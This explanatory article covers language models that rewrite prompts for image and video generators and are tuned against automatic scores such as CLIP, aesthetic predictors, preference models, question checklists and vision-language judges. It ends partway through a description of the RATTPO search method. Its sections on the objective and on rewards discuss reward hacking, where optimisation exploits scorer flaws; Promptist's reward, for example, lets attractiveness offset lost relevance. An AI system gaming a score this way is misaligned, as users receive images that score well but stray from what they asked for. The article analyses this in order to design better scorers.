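# Language models as prompt writers for image and video generators, optimised against automatic quality scores

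## A language model that writes prompts for an image or video generator

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and returns a picture. A text-to-video generator returns a video clip. People usually type short prompts, and these often don't get the best results from the generator. Many developers therefore use a language model to turn the user's request into a fuller prompt, which is then passed to the generator. Researchers call this model a prompt enhancer, rewriter or optimiser, and "prompt writer" here covers all three.

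Developers can also tune the prompt writer automatically. They generate images from its prompts, score the images with a program, and keep or reinforce the prompts whose images score well. This is fast because no person has to look at the images, but it also means developers may not notice when the score rises and the images don't improve.

### Why the best wording differs from what people type

Most current generators are diffusion models. A neural network called a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. The generator starts from random noise and removes it over a number of steps, guided by these vectors. The same prompt therefore gives a different picture for each noise sample.

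The generator learns to follow prompts from images paired with captions. In large training sets, these captions used to come from the web, where they are often incomplete or wrong. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, shows a photograph of a bathtub whose web caption is an advertisement for a plumbing shop. They trained a captioning model to write long descriptions instead, covering background, visible text, style and colour, and generators trained on these descriptions followed prompts better. But a generator adapts to the kind of text in its training set and does poorly on other kinds. In the paper's extreme example, a generator trained only on captions that begin with a space will not work properly on prompts without one. A generator trained on paragraph-long captions has a milder form of this problem with five-word prompts.

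In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained generators on the same images with different mixes of long and short captions, then tested them on GenEval, a benchmark that uses short prompts and gives scores from 0 to 1.

| Long captions in training | Original short prompts | Same prompts repeated 12 times | Prompts rewritten by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
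| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

For the generator trained only on long captions, repeating the prompt twelve times (middle column) achieves more than half the gain from rewriting it, even though repetition adds no information. So at least on this benchmark, a prompt writer helps partly by producing text of the expected length. The table also suggests why developers did not solve the problem by training on short captions. A generator trained that way does better on short prompts, but its best score is lower.

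*Waver* (2025), the paper on ByteDance's video generator, also rewrites user inputs to bring them as close as possible to the training captions. It uses GPT-4.1, an off-the-shelf language model, and includes several real training captions in the model's instructions as examples.

Rewriting a prompt can make the results worse. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026) reports that Wan, Alibaba's video generator, scored 37.7% on a visual reasoning task with its built-in prompt writer and 42.3% without it. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) sets the sensible standard that a prompt writer should never do worse than leaving the request alone, which Wan's released prompt writer did not meet on this task.

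People first dealt with the mismatch by hand, adding style words such as "highly detailed" or "trending on artstation" to their requests. Hao, Chi and colleagues, in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), trained a small language model, Promptist, to do this automatically. They also tested adding fixed groups of popular tags to every request. The benefit varied a good deal between kinds of request, which is a reason to fit the words to the request. With DALL-E 3 in 2023, OpenAI moved from tags to full sentences, using GPT-4 to expand each short caption into a descriptive paragraph. By 2026 the prompt writer had become a standard component. The one in *Wan-Image* (2026) writes 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments) per prompt. Zhu, Shao and colleagues, in *WanPE* (2026), list Kling 3.0, Seedance 2.5, MiniMax-H3 and HappyHorse 1.1 among the commercial video systems that have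 one built in. Their own prompt writer has 397 billion parameters, compared with Promptist's 117 million.

### One turn of the loop

Promptist is old, but it is still the easiest system to follow step by step.

1. A user types "A rabbit is wearing a space suit".
2. The prompt writer keeps the sentence and appends "digital Art, Greg rutkowski, Trending cinematographic artstation". (Greg Rutkowski is a fantasy illustrator, and ArtStation is a site where digital artists show their work.)
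3. The generator, here Stable Diffusion, renders three images from three different noise samples. It is frozen, meaning that nothing in the loop changes its weights.
4. A scorer gives each image a number, and the loop averages the three. Promptist's score combines relevance to the request with predicted attractiveness.
5. The number goes back to the start. In test-time search, the loop keeps the best prompts found so far for this one request and tries more. In training, an update makes the prompt writer more likely to produce high-scoring prompts for future requests as well.

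Hao and colleagues report that the plain request gave crude images and the optimised prompt gave brighter, more expressive ones. However, none of the added words describes the rabbit or the suit. They move the picture towards a style the user didn't ask for, so somebody who wanted a photograph would get a digital painting. Hao and colleagues list this as a limitation, explaining that the prompts they collected from the web for training tend to produce artwork because most of them name an artist.

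The loop has changed little since. In the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), a nine-billion-parameter prompt writer proposes candidate prompts, a frozen generator renders them, and the reward combines a vision-language model's grades for consistency and attractiveness with fixed rules about the text. *APE* (2026) explains that a prompt writer learns from rendered images instead of reference rewrites because a request has no single correct rewrite.

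### The objective

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Agnostic Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, state the aim as a formula, given here in slightly different notation:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{S}(p_0)} J(p), \qquad J(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(I, p_0)\right] \;\text{ with }\; I \sim G(p)$$

$p_0$ is the user's original request, $p$ is a candidate prompt, and $\mathcal{S}(p_0)$ is the set of all prompts that keep the meaning of the request. $G$ is the generator, and $I \sim G(p)$ is an image drawn at random from those that $G$ produces for $p$. $R(I, p_0)$ is the score of that image, judged against the request. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the images that $G$ might produce for $p$, so $J(p)$ is the average score of $p$. "arg max" picks the prompt with the highest $J(p)$, and $p^{*}$ is that prompt.

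It is impossible to average a prompt's score over every possible image, so Kim and colleagues average over three. They use the same three noise samples for every candidate, so that no prompt scores higher just because it got luckier noise. This makes the comparison fairer, but with only three samples, a long search will partly select prompts that happen to suit them.

The other difficulty is checking whether a prompt belongs to $\mathcal{S}(p_0)$. For video, Zhu and colleagues define this set as the prompts that meet every separate requirement in the request, with no omission, alteration or contradiction. No program can check this with certainty. In their system, a language model grades each prompt from 0 to 100 for how well it preserves the requirements, so the hard constraint becomes one more score to maximise.

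The second argument of $R$ is the original request $p_0$, not the rewritten prompt $p$. If the scorer compared each image with $p$, the prompt writer could raise its score by writing prompts that are easy to draw. For example, it could write "A rabbit", and the images would match that prompt almost perfectly, but the space suit would be gone. Scoring against $p_0$ lowers the score when the suit is missing. Promptist follows this rule throughout, and *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) also tells its prompt writer that the evaluator judges the image against the original request and never receives the rewrite. The rule only affects the parts of a score that take the request into account. A score for attractiveness alone would rate a beautiful picture just as highly if it showed the wrong thing.

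### What the score replaces

Ideally the user would supply $R$ by rating each image, but training uses too many images for a person to rate. Hao and colleagues report 12,000 training steps with a batch of 256 prompts and three images per prompt. That is about nine million images if every step used a fresh batch, or more than two million if the 12,000 steps include the four passes that training made over each batch. Even at the lower figure, a person who spent five seconds on each image would need over 3,000 hours.

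People can judge the results on a smaller scale. Zhu and colleagues refined one hand-written rewriting instruction through 27 versions with blind human comparisons, and for their evaluation 60 film professionals made roughly 11,000 pairwise judgements. This works for choosing between finished systems but is far too slow to guide each update of a model in training. With video, even automatic scoring is slow, because the generator has to render each clip before it can be scored. *CAPE-T2V* (Jia, Hua and Zhang, 2026), for instance, samples nine videos per test prompt to reduce the effect of chance. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation*, argue that the delay slows development, and propose grading the written prompt directly.

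Any automatic score is a stand-in for human judgement, and it has errors. In ordinary use these matter little, since some images score too high and others too low. But an optimisation loop looks for the images that score highest, and an image can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. The longer the search runs, the more chances it has to find overrated images.

Gaming the score, also called reward hacking, means raising the reward by exploiting flaws in the scorer while the output gets no closer to what people wanted, or gets further from it. This can happen without any intent by the prompt writer, because the loop keeps whatever raises the score.

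A mild form of this occurred with Promptist. When the prompt writer produced very long rewrites, especially of very short requests, the results were sometimes "aesthetically pleasing but misleading". Promptist's training therefore varied the maximum length at random so that the model would not explore only long prompts.

### Changing the prompt or retraining the generator

The same scores can also train the generator itself, which the Qwen team does in a separate stage. The choice between changing the prompt and retraining the generator depends first on access. Changing the prompt requires only sending text and receiving images. The search method of Kim and colleagues needs no weights or gradients (the internal signals that training uses), so it works on a generator that is only available as a paid online service. Retraining needs the weights, so only the company can retrain most commercial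 systems.

Most of the commercial video systems that Zhu and colleagues tested put the company's own prompt writer and the generator behind a single interface, so the company's model may rewrite a prompt that an outsider has already optimised. MiniMax-H3 and LTX-2.5 are exceptions in that comparison because they let users reach the generator directly.

Improving the prompts usually takes less computing than training the generator, but not always. Test-time search needs no training, but it repeats its work at every request: a budget of 160 candidate prompts with three images each means generating 480 images for one user. Training Promptist took 32 graphics processors two and a half days, and Kim and colleagues put the training of a later prompt writer at about four processor-days. Jia and colleagues used 32 much larger processors for each run that fine-tuned an existing video model on 54,000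 clips. The experiments behind *i1*, which builds a generator from scratch, used more than 700,000 hours on Google's AI chips. However, the WanPE experiments trained only prompt writers and ran on 512 processors, so a very large prompt writer can take more computing than a modest round of fine-tuning on the generator.

A prompt can only bring out what the generator is already able to draw, so searching for better prompts won't help with an alphabet it cannot render. The Qwen team therefore sorts failures by cause. If the generator lacks the knowledge, the team gives it more training data. If it has the ability but the prompt was poor or misunderstood, the case goes to the prompt writer. The same diagnosis would be a useful first step for anyone building such a system.

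A prompt writer can be used with different generators, within limits. Hao and colleagues note that hand-made prompts often don't transfer even between versions of the same generator. WanPE's prompts did transfer to two other companies' video generators, but only after another language model had converted them to each generator's format. Human judges preferred the resulting videos to those made with the generators' native prompt writers.

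The two approaches can also be combined. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned video generators on captions written by the same model that would later write their prompts. These generators scored 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points higher on all three benchmarks than generators fine-tuned on similarly structured captions from a different model.

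## Choosing the automatic score

An optimisation loop pushes up whatever score it is given, so the choice of scorer determines which images count as better. Some scorers rate the image alone. Others measure how well it matches the request, either as a whole or one fact at a time.

### CLIP similarity

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained on pictures with their captions. Each network turns its input into a vector, and training brought the vector of each picture close to that of its own caption. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

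$$\mathrm{CLIP}(I,p_0)=\frac{u(I)\cdot v(p_0)}{\lVert u(I)\rVert\,\lVert v(p_0)\rVert}$$

Here $u(I)$ is the vector of the image and $v(p_0)$ is the vector of the request. The maximum score is 1, but real images score far lower. In Promptist's tests, images from plain requests averaged 0.28.

CLIP similarity takes little compute, but it represents the whole request as a single vector. If the user asks for a brown dog and a black cat, an image with the colours swapped still contains the right objects and colours, and can score almost as well as a correct one. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) leaves CLIP similarity out of its evaluation because the score can miss failures of realism, visual quality and fine composition. CLIP's text network also reads at most 77 tokens, which is enough for "A rabbit is wearing a space suit" but not for a request as long as a long paragraph.

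### The aesthetic score

The usual aesthetic predictor comes from LAION, the organisation behind a large public collection of web images. It scores an image without using the request, by applying a linear formula to CLIP's image vector. Its developers fitted the formula to people's ratings of pictures.

The predictor also favours some styles and subjects over others. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) shows that it gives disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots, and attributes this to training data from communities that share AI-generated pictures. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the same predictor, found that images with captions mentioning women were more likely to pass a high threshold, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to fall below it. A prompt writer often fills in details that the user left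 open, so it could learn the same preferences without anyone intending it.

### Preference models

To build a preference model, researchers show people two images for the same prompt, record which one they choose, and train a network to predict the choice. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer image $A$ to image $B$ depends on the difference between their scores:

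$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(A)-s(B))}}$$

Only differences between scores matter here. A score of 0.30 means nothing by itself, and a gap of 0.01 may be large for one model and trivial for another.

PickScore and HPSv2 (Human Preference Score) are versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices between images. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another image-and-text model. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) reports that ImageReward was trained on 137,000 preference samples and PickScore on more than 500,000 images. HPSv3 (2025) replaces CLIP with a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model and was trained on about a million pairs.

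A preference model gives one score for both looks and faithfulness to the request, and the people whose votes train it often favour looks. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 commercial generators on a public leaderboard, where users vote between images, and on a detailed check of whether each image met its request. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on the leaderboard but fourth of the 11 for faithfulness. Even a model that predicted those votes perfectly would undervalue Recraft V4 for a user who needs every detail right.

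### Questions about the request

TIFA (2023) uses a language model to turn the request into short questions. A vision-language model then answers them from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. DSG (Davidsonian Scene Graph) also records which questions depend on others.

For example, *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) splits the request "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" into seven facts. The table applies DSG's rule to an imaginary image with four white bicycles and no cows.

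| Question | Depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are there bicycles? | nothing | 1 |
| Are there four bicycles? | bicycles | 1 |
| Are the bicycles white? | bicycles | 1 |
| Are there cows? | nothing | 0 |
| Are there three cows? | cows | 0 |
| Are the cows plastic? | cows | 0 |
| Are the bicycles in front of the cows? | bicycles, cows | 0 |

The semantic accuracy is 3/7, or 43%. In general,

$$s(I)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

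where $n$ is the number of questions and $y_i$ is 1 if the image passes question $i$ and 0 otherwise. Once the cows are missing, DSG fails the last three questions without asking them. Otherwise the model might notice some other plastic object and answer "yes" about the cows. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?*, use this procedure to find out which parts of a request a prompt writer should repair. The rule also matters in training. When Ban and colleagues trained a generator on such a checklist without it, that generator won only 45.8% of comparisons against one trained with the rule.

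VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" to a single question, whether the image shows the whole request. Kamath and colleagues combine the two ideas in Soft-TIFA, which averages the probabilities of the correct answers to questions about each fact. The kind of average matters. Suppose six facts have a probability of 0.95 and the seventh 0.10. The arithmetic mean is 0.83, which gives generous partial credit. The geometric mean is 0.69 because one very low value pulls it down, so it suits a user for whom one wrong detail spoils the picture.

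Kamath and colleagues tested how often each method scores a correct image above an incorrect one. The geometric version of Soft-TIFA did so 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. But they built their test requests from templates, so templates could also supply a question for every fact in a request. For an ordinary request, a language model has to write the questions and may miss a fact.

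The answers contain errors too. Ban and colleagues had a person label 1,810 questions about images for real user requests. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, agreed with the person on 91.9% of them. At about 18 questions per request, that is one or two wrong answers per image, so a one-question lead is weak evidence that one image is better than another. This is still progress, since Saxon et al. (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, found that TIFA and DSG, with the models of that time, did not clearly beat CLIP similarity on difficult, naturally occurring errors.

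Better answers won't help with anything the questions leave out. If nobody asks about the bicycles' wheels, an image with bent wheels passes.

### Object detectors

A detector draws a labelled box around each object it recognises. GenEval, the benchmark from the caption experiment above, counts the boxes to check the number of objects, compares their coordinates to check positions, and uses CLIP on each box to check colour. Other programs check lettering. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, includes a reward from a program that reads the text in the image.

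These rules are transparent, but they fail in ordinary cases. For a suitcase under a table, the two boxes overlap so much that GenEval would probably reject a correct picture. GenEval's detector was also trained on a fixed set of photographs, and newer generators draw objects differently. Kamath and colleagues collected over 23,000 human judgements on images from eight generators. GenEval's score was within three points of the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022), but 17.7 points below it for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025). In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked as failures and classified 190 of them as meeting the request.

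The error would matter less if it stayed the same when the prompt changed, but it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues also scored images from rewritten prompts:

| Generator | Gain from rewriting, by GenEval | Gain from rewriting, by people |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-dev | 16.7 points | 22.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 6.7 points | 3.6 points |

So GenEval understated the benefit of rewriting for one generator and showed nearly twice the actual benefit for the other. The gains that Zeng and colleagues measured on GenEval are uncertain for the same reason.

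### Vision-language judges

A developer can also use a general model such as Gemini or GPT-5 to grade an image or pick the better of two. The instructions can include any criteria, such as layout, lettering and realism.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges and older scorers on 1,000 pairs of images for which professional annotators had a clear preference. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

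| Scorer | Kind | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | similarity | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | preference model | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | preference model | 54.7% |
| VQAScore | one question | 58.3% |
| PickScore | preference model | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | preference model | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | judge | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | judge (open weights) | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | judge | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | judge | 74.4% |

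The figures are worse than they would be in everyday use, because Hu and colleagues removed pairs on which a panel of nine models almost always agreed. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. CLIP similarity was barely better than chance on these pairs. Hu and colleagues suggest that the older preference models do poorly because they were trained on images from much earlier generators.

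In the same test, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from two different generators, but on only 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. For Qwen3-VL-32B the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. A prompt writer with a frozen generator always produces pairs of the second, harder kind, because only the prompt changes. Asking a judge nine times and taking the majority answer hardly helped, adding about one point for the GPT and Gemini models and nothing for Qwen.

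A company can also change or withdraw a closed model, and then nobody can reproduce the score, so Kamath and colleagues recommend open models. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) follows that advice by using Soft-TIFA with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. As a check, a second open model from another developer answers the same questions. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (November 2026), however, still reports the older PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and aesthetic scores.

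### Promptist's reward, worked through

Promptist's reward combines two of the simplest scorers. For a request $p_0$ and a rewritten prompt $p$, Hao and colleagues use

$$R = \left[A(I_p)-A(I_{p_0})\right]+\min\left(20\times\mathrm{CLIP}(I_p,p_0)-5.6,\;0\right)$$

$A$ is the aesthetic score, $I_p$ is an image from the rewritten prompt, and $I_{p_0}$ is one from the plain request. Training also subtracts a penalty, not shown here, for moving too far from the starting model.

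The bracketed term rises with any gain in attractiveness. The second term is zero when CLIP similarity is 0.28, since 20 × 0.28 = 5.6. The "min" keeps it at zero above that point, so further gains in relevance don't raise the score. Below 0.28, each drop of 0.01 in similarity lowers the score by 0.2.

Hao and colleagues report average scores on DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts:

| | Plain request | Promptist | Effect on reward |
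|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.47 | 6.26 | +0.79 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.28 | 0.26 | −0.40 |
| Total | | | +0.39 |

The reward rises by about 0.39 even though the images match the requests less well, as measured by CLIP. The reward formula lets a gain in attractiveness offset a loss of relevance, and training produced prompts that have this effect.

The calculation is only approximate, because it puts rounded averages into a formula that Hao and colleagues apply to individual images. Rounding CLIP similarity to two decimals can by itself move the result by 0.1 either way. The close match to the paper's reported gain of 0.36 is also partly luck. For Promptist before reward training, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.08, but the paper reports 0.29.

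It is also unclear how much the users lost. Hao and colleagues consider images with a similarity of around 0.26 relevant enough, and hand-engineered prompts scored 0.26 too. The drop might come from a change of style or from missing objects in some of the images, and CLIP similarity cannot distinguish between the two. Their human evaluation doesn't resolve this either, because the annotators judged which images were more pleasing, not which ones matched the request.

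### What each reward improves and damages

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when different scorers drive the optimisation. They trained the image generator itself, Janus-Pro, and not a prompt writer. Each run used one of four rewards:

- HPS, the preference model
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
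- HPS and the detector together

Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and eight scorers tracked the results.

Using HPS as the reward raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of objects and meaning. The images had vivid backgrounds and unnaturally strong colours, and after about 1,200 steps the scores began to collapse. With the detector or the fine-tuned judge as the reward, the images matched their prompts better but scored lower for preference and attractiveness. They were less varied and showed simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre. Combining HPS and the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images remained oversaturated. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward (a vision-language model that gives one overall score) did not improve steadily in any run.

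All four rewards also produced physically impossible images, with warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the scorers failed to prevent these flaws, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly flawed image for the same prompt. A scorer received one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

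| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS did no better than chance, and the aesthetic score favoured the flawed image more often than the clean one. The detector and the fine-tuned judge mostly gave both images the same score, so optimising prompts against either would do little to reduce or increase flaws.

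Hong and colleagues added their own score, ArtifactReward. It is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They improved the question automatically, using about 200 labelled images. In each round, a language model reviewed the mistakes, proposed new wordings and kept those that best separated clean from flawed images. The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. Hong and colleagues don't state whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used for tuning, so 0.80 may overestimate performance on new images.

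They then added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards and trained again. The table shows how the smaller, one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro model scored on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images. In each cell, the arrow points from the score with the original reward to the score with ArtifactReward added.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
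| None (untrained) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| HPS | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 |
| Detector | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| HPS and detector | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 |

Realism improved in every run. Attractiveness fell in the two runs that included HPS and held steady or rose in the others. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour. If GPT-4o, like HPS, gives higher scores to images with strong colour, part of the fall may not be a real loss of attractiveness.

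In the same table, all four rewards improved the small model on all three measures even without ArtifactReward, which complicates the account of damage. The results for the seven-billion-parameter version fit that account better, since HPS alone cut its realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and left its overall WISE score below that of the untrained model. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports another test, of how faithful images are to reality, in which HPS alone left both model sizes slightly below their starting points and HPS with ArtifactReward put both well above. But all these results come from model judges, and GPT-4o agreed with people on only 60.3% of Hu and colleagues' pairs.

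A prompt writer can do less of this kind of damage, because it cannot make a frozen generator learn new kinds of flaw. It can still steer towards the flawed or oversaturated images the generator already produces, and a reward made from HPS or the aesthetic score would do little to discourage that.

### Choosing and combining scorers

The automatic score should suit what the images are for. If requests list several objects with colours, counts and positions, a checklist with DSG's dependency rule is a good fit because it checks those details. Posters and packaging also need a program that reads the text in the image. If requests are loose and users mainly want an appealing picture, a preference model fits better than the aesthetic score because it takes the request into account. Photographs of people need a check for artifacts.

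Agreement with people is a reasonable first filter, but it doesn't show how well a scorer will work under optimisation. When Hu and colleagues had scorers pick the best of eight candidates, those that agreed more with people also made better picks. Long training is a harder test than picking from eight candidates. Ban and colleagues trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one scorer at a time, then had a separate judge compare each trained version with the untrained model. The version trained on PickScore won 52.2% of comparisons. The version trained on HPSv3, which had agreed with people slightly more often than PickScore in Hu and colleagues' test, won only 32.9%. The version trained on ImageReward, the best of the existing scorers on the artifact test, won 32.8%.

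Adding more scorers of the same kind doesn't fix this. Ban and colleagues also trained a model on the sum of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, and it had a 38.2% win rate against the untrained model. They blame a bias towards attractiveness that all four scorers share. Scorers may share biases partly because they are built on the same model. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) notes that PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic predictor all use CLIP to process the image.

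Pairing scorers that measure different things worked. On another generator, FLUX.1-dev, training on PickScore alone lowered faithfulness by 1.1%, and training on the checklist alone lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Ban and colleagues checked the combination on Stable Diffusion with 1,899 human votes. People preferred it to the four-scorer version in 70.2% of comparisons and to the untrained model in 55.9%, a modest gain. Like Hong and colleagues, they trained the generator and kept the prompts fixed.

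Combining scores means deciding how much of one quality is worth how much of another. Take a weighted sum of faithfulness $F$ and attractiveness $A$:

$$R = w_F F + w_A A$$

If the attractiveness score $A$ rises by one unit, the faithfulness score $F$ can fall by $w_A/w_F$ without changing the reward. The optimisation will therefore sacrifice faithfulness for attractiveness wherever attractiveness is easier to gain. In Promptist's reward, one aesthetic point offsets a fall of 0.05 in CLIP similarity below the 0.28 mark. The formula caps the credit for relevance but doesn't limit how much relevance the prompt writer can give up.

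The weights alone don't reveal the rate, because scorers use different scales. Suppose the candidate images for a request differ by about 0.01 on a preference model and by 0.2 on a checklist. With equal weights, the checklist decides almost everything. Ban and colleagues therefore rescale each score among the images for the same prompt before adding them:

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad A=\sum_k w_k A_k$$

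where $r_k$ is an image's score from scorer $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score among those images. This makes the weights easier to interpret, but an exchange rate remains: with equal weights, one standard deviation of attractiveness buys one of faithfulness. If all the candidates are about equally attractive, even a trivial difference can count for a lot. In Ban and colleagues' comparison, the rescaled version beat a plain weighted sum only 51.3% of the time, so the choice of scorers probably matters more than the method of adding them.

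When a requirement must not be sacrificed for a more attractive image, a minimum works better than a weight. A developer could reject any prompt whose images satisfy fewer of the requested facts than those from the plain request, and then choose the prompt with the most attractive images from the rest. Liu and colleagues use a stricter rule in their system, which keeps the image from a rewritten prompt only if its semantic accuracy is higher than that of the image from the original prompt. With a minimum, no gain in attractiveness can make up for a cow that the checklist finds missing, although the checklist's errors will sometimes let a worse image through.

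## Searching for a better prompt without training

A developer with a scorer can improve prompts without training a model. For each request, a program tries several prompts, scores their images and keeps the best. Search methods differ mainly in how they decide what to try next, and they generate from two to several hundred images per request.

### Best-of-N paraphrasing

In the simplest method, a language model writes N paraphrases of the request, the generator renders each one, and the program returns the paraphrase whose images score highest. Kim and colleagues use this as a baseline for their own method. They ask the language model for eight rewrites at a time, up to 160 in total, each under 70 words and with the same meaning as the original. The language model never sees the scores, so it cannot use them to improve later paraphrases.

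Part of the improvement is luck. Suppose all 160 paraphrases were equally good and their scores differed only by chance. If single images vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each prompt's score is the average of three images, the best of the 160 would still appear to beat the true average by about

$$2.66 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.5\,\sigma$$

where 2.66 is the expected maximum of 160 draws from a standard normal distribution. A user who takes one of the images already rendered loses nothing by this, since those images did score well. But someone who saves the winning prompt and uses it again with new noise should expect lower scores.

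A program can also keep the user's wording and vary only the noise. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* describes this as best-of-n sampling, which generates n images from one prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. In *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with paraphrasing, using 600 images per request and difficult requests from the PartiPrompts test collection. The best images from the unchanged request had higher DSG scores than the best images from the paraphrases. The researchers suggest that some paraphrases strayed too far from what the user meant.

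If the aim is one good picture, any rewriting method should beat the baseline of rendering the original request many times. This result may not hold for newer generators, though. The GenEval experiment with long and short captions showed that generators trained on long captions do badly on short requests. Paraphrasing the request can fix that problem, unlike rendering it again with new noise.

### Giving the language model its earlier scores

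Paraphrasing wastes the information that earlier attempts provide about which wordings work. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) put that information into the language model's instructions. Their method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), gives the model a description of the task and a list of earlier solutions with their scores, and asks it for new solutions. The program scores these, adds them to the list and repeats the process, without changing the model's weights.

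One of OPRO's first uses was to improve instructions for language models. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) gives an example where the aim is to find an opening phrase that helps a model solve school mathematics problems. The example lists "The answer is" with a score of 51 and "Let's solve the problem" with 72, and the optimising model has to write a phrase that scores higher.

Mañas and colleagues adapted the idea to images with OPT2I, which starts from the user's request and its score. In each round, a language model writes five new prompts, the generator renders four images for each, and a scorer compares the images with the original request. The system keeps only the five best prompts so far. The language model also receives the individual questions and answers behind the DSG score, because in early trials a single CLIP score gave it too little information about what to fix. The search stops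 after 30 rounds or when a prompt reaches a perfect score.

The table shows the average gain in DSG score on the PartiPrompts requests, in percentage points. Both methods had the same limits on the number of prompts and images. CDM-M is a diffusion model whose text encoder is a larger language model than the one in Stable Diffusion.

| Language model and generator | Paraphrasing | OPT2I |
|---|---|---|
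| Llama 2, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | +19.2 | +22.2 |
| GPT-3.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | +19.1 | +19.8 |
| Llama 2, CDM-M | +22.2 | +24.9 |

Most of the gain came from trying many prompts and picking the best one. The history added between 0.7 and 3.0 points, but only about half a point or less on ordinary photo captions. Those captions already scored 86.5% before optimisation, so no method could have gained more than 13.5 points on them.

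With a total of 150 prompts, the search worked better when it used more rounds with fewer prompts each, because the model got feedback more often. But results got worse again when each round had only one prompt.

The successful rewrites usually described a missing object in more detail or moved it to the front of the sentence. For "four teacups surrounding a kettle", one rewrite began with the kettle at the centre. All the optimised prompts for that request scored 100%, but Mañas and colleagues report that the number of teacups was still wrong. Because OPT2I stops searching when a prompt gets a perfect score, this scoring error ended the search.

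### RATTPO's two language models

OPT2I's instructions are specific to the score, so a developer has to write new ones for each new scorer. Kim and colleagues' method, RATTPO (Reward-Agnostic Test-Time Prompt Optimization), avoids this rewriting by having a second language model infer what earns a high score.

1. The first language model receives the request and writes eight rewrites. In the first round this is the same as paraphrasing.
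2. The generator renders three images for each rewrite.
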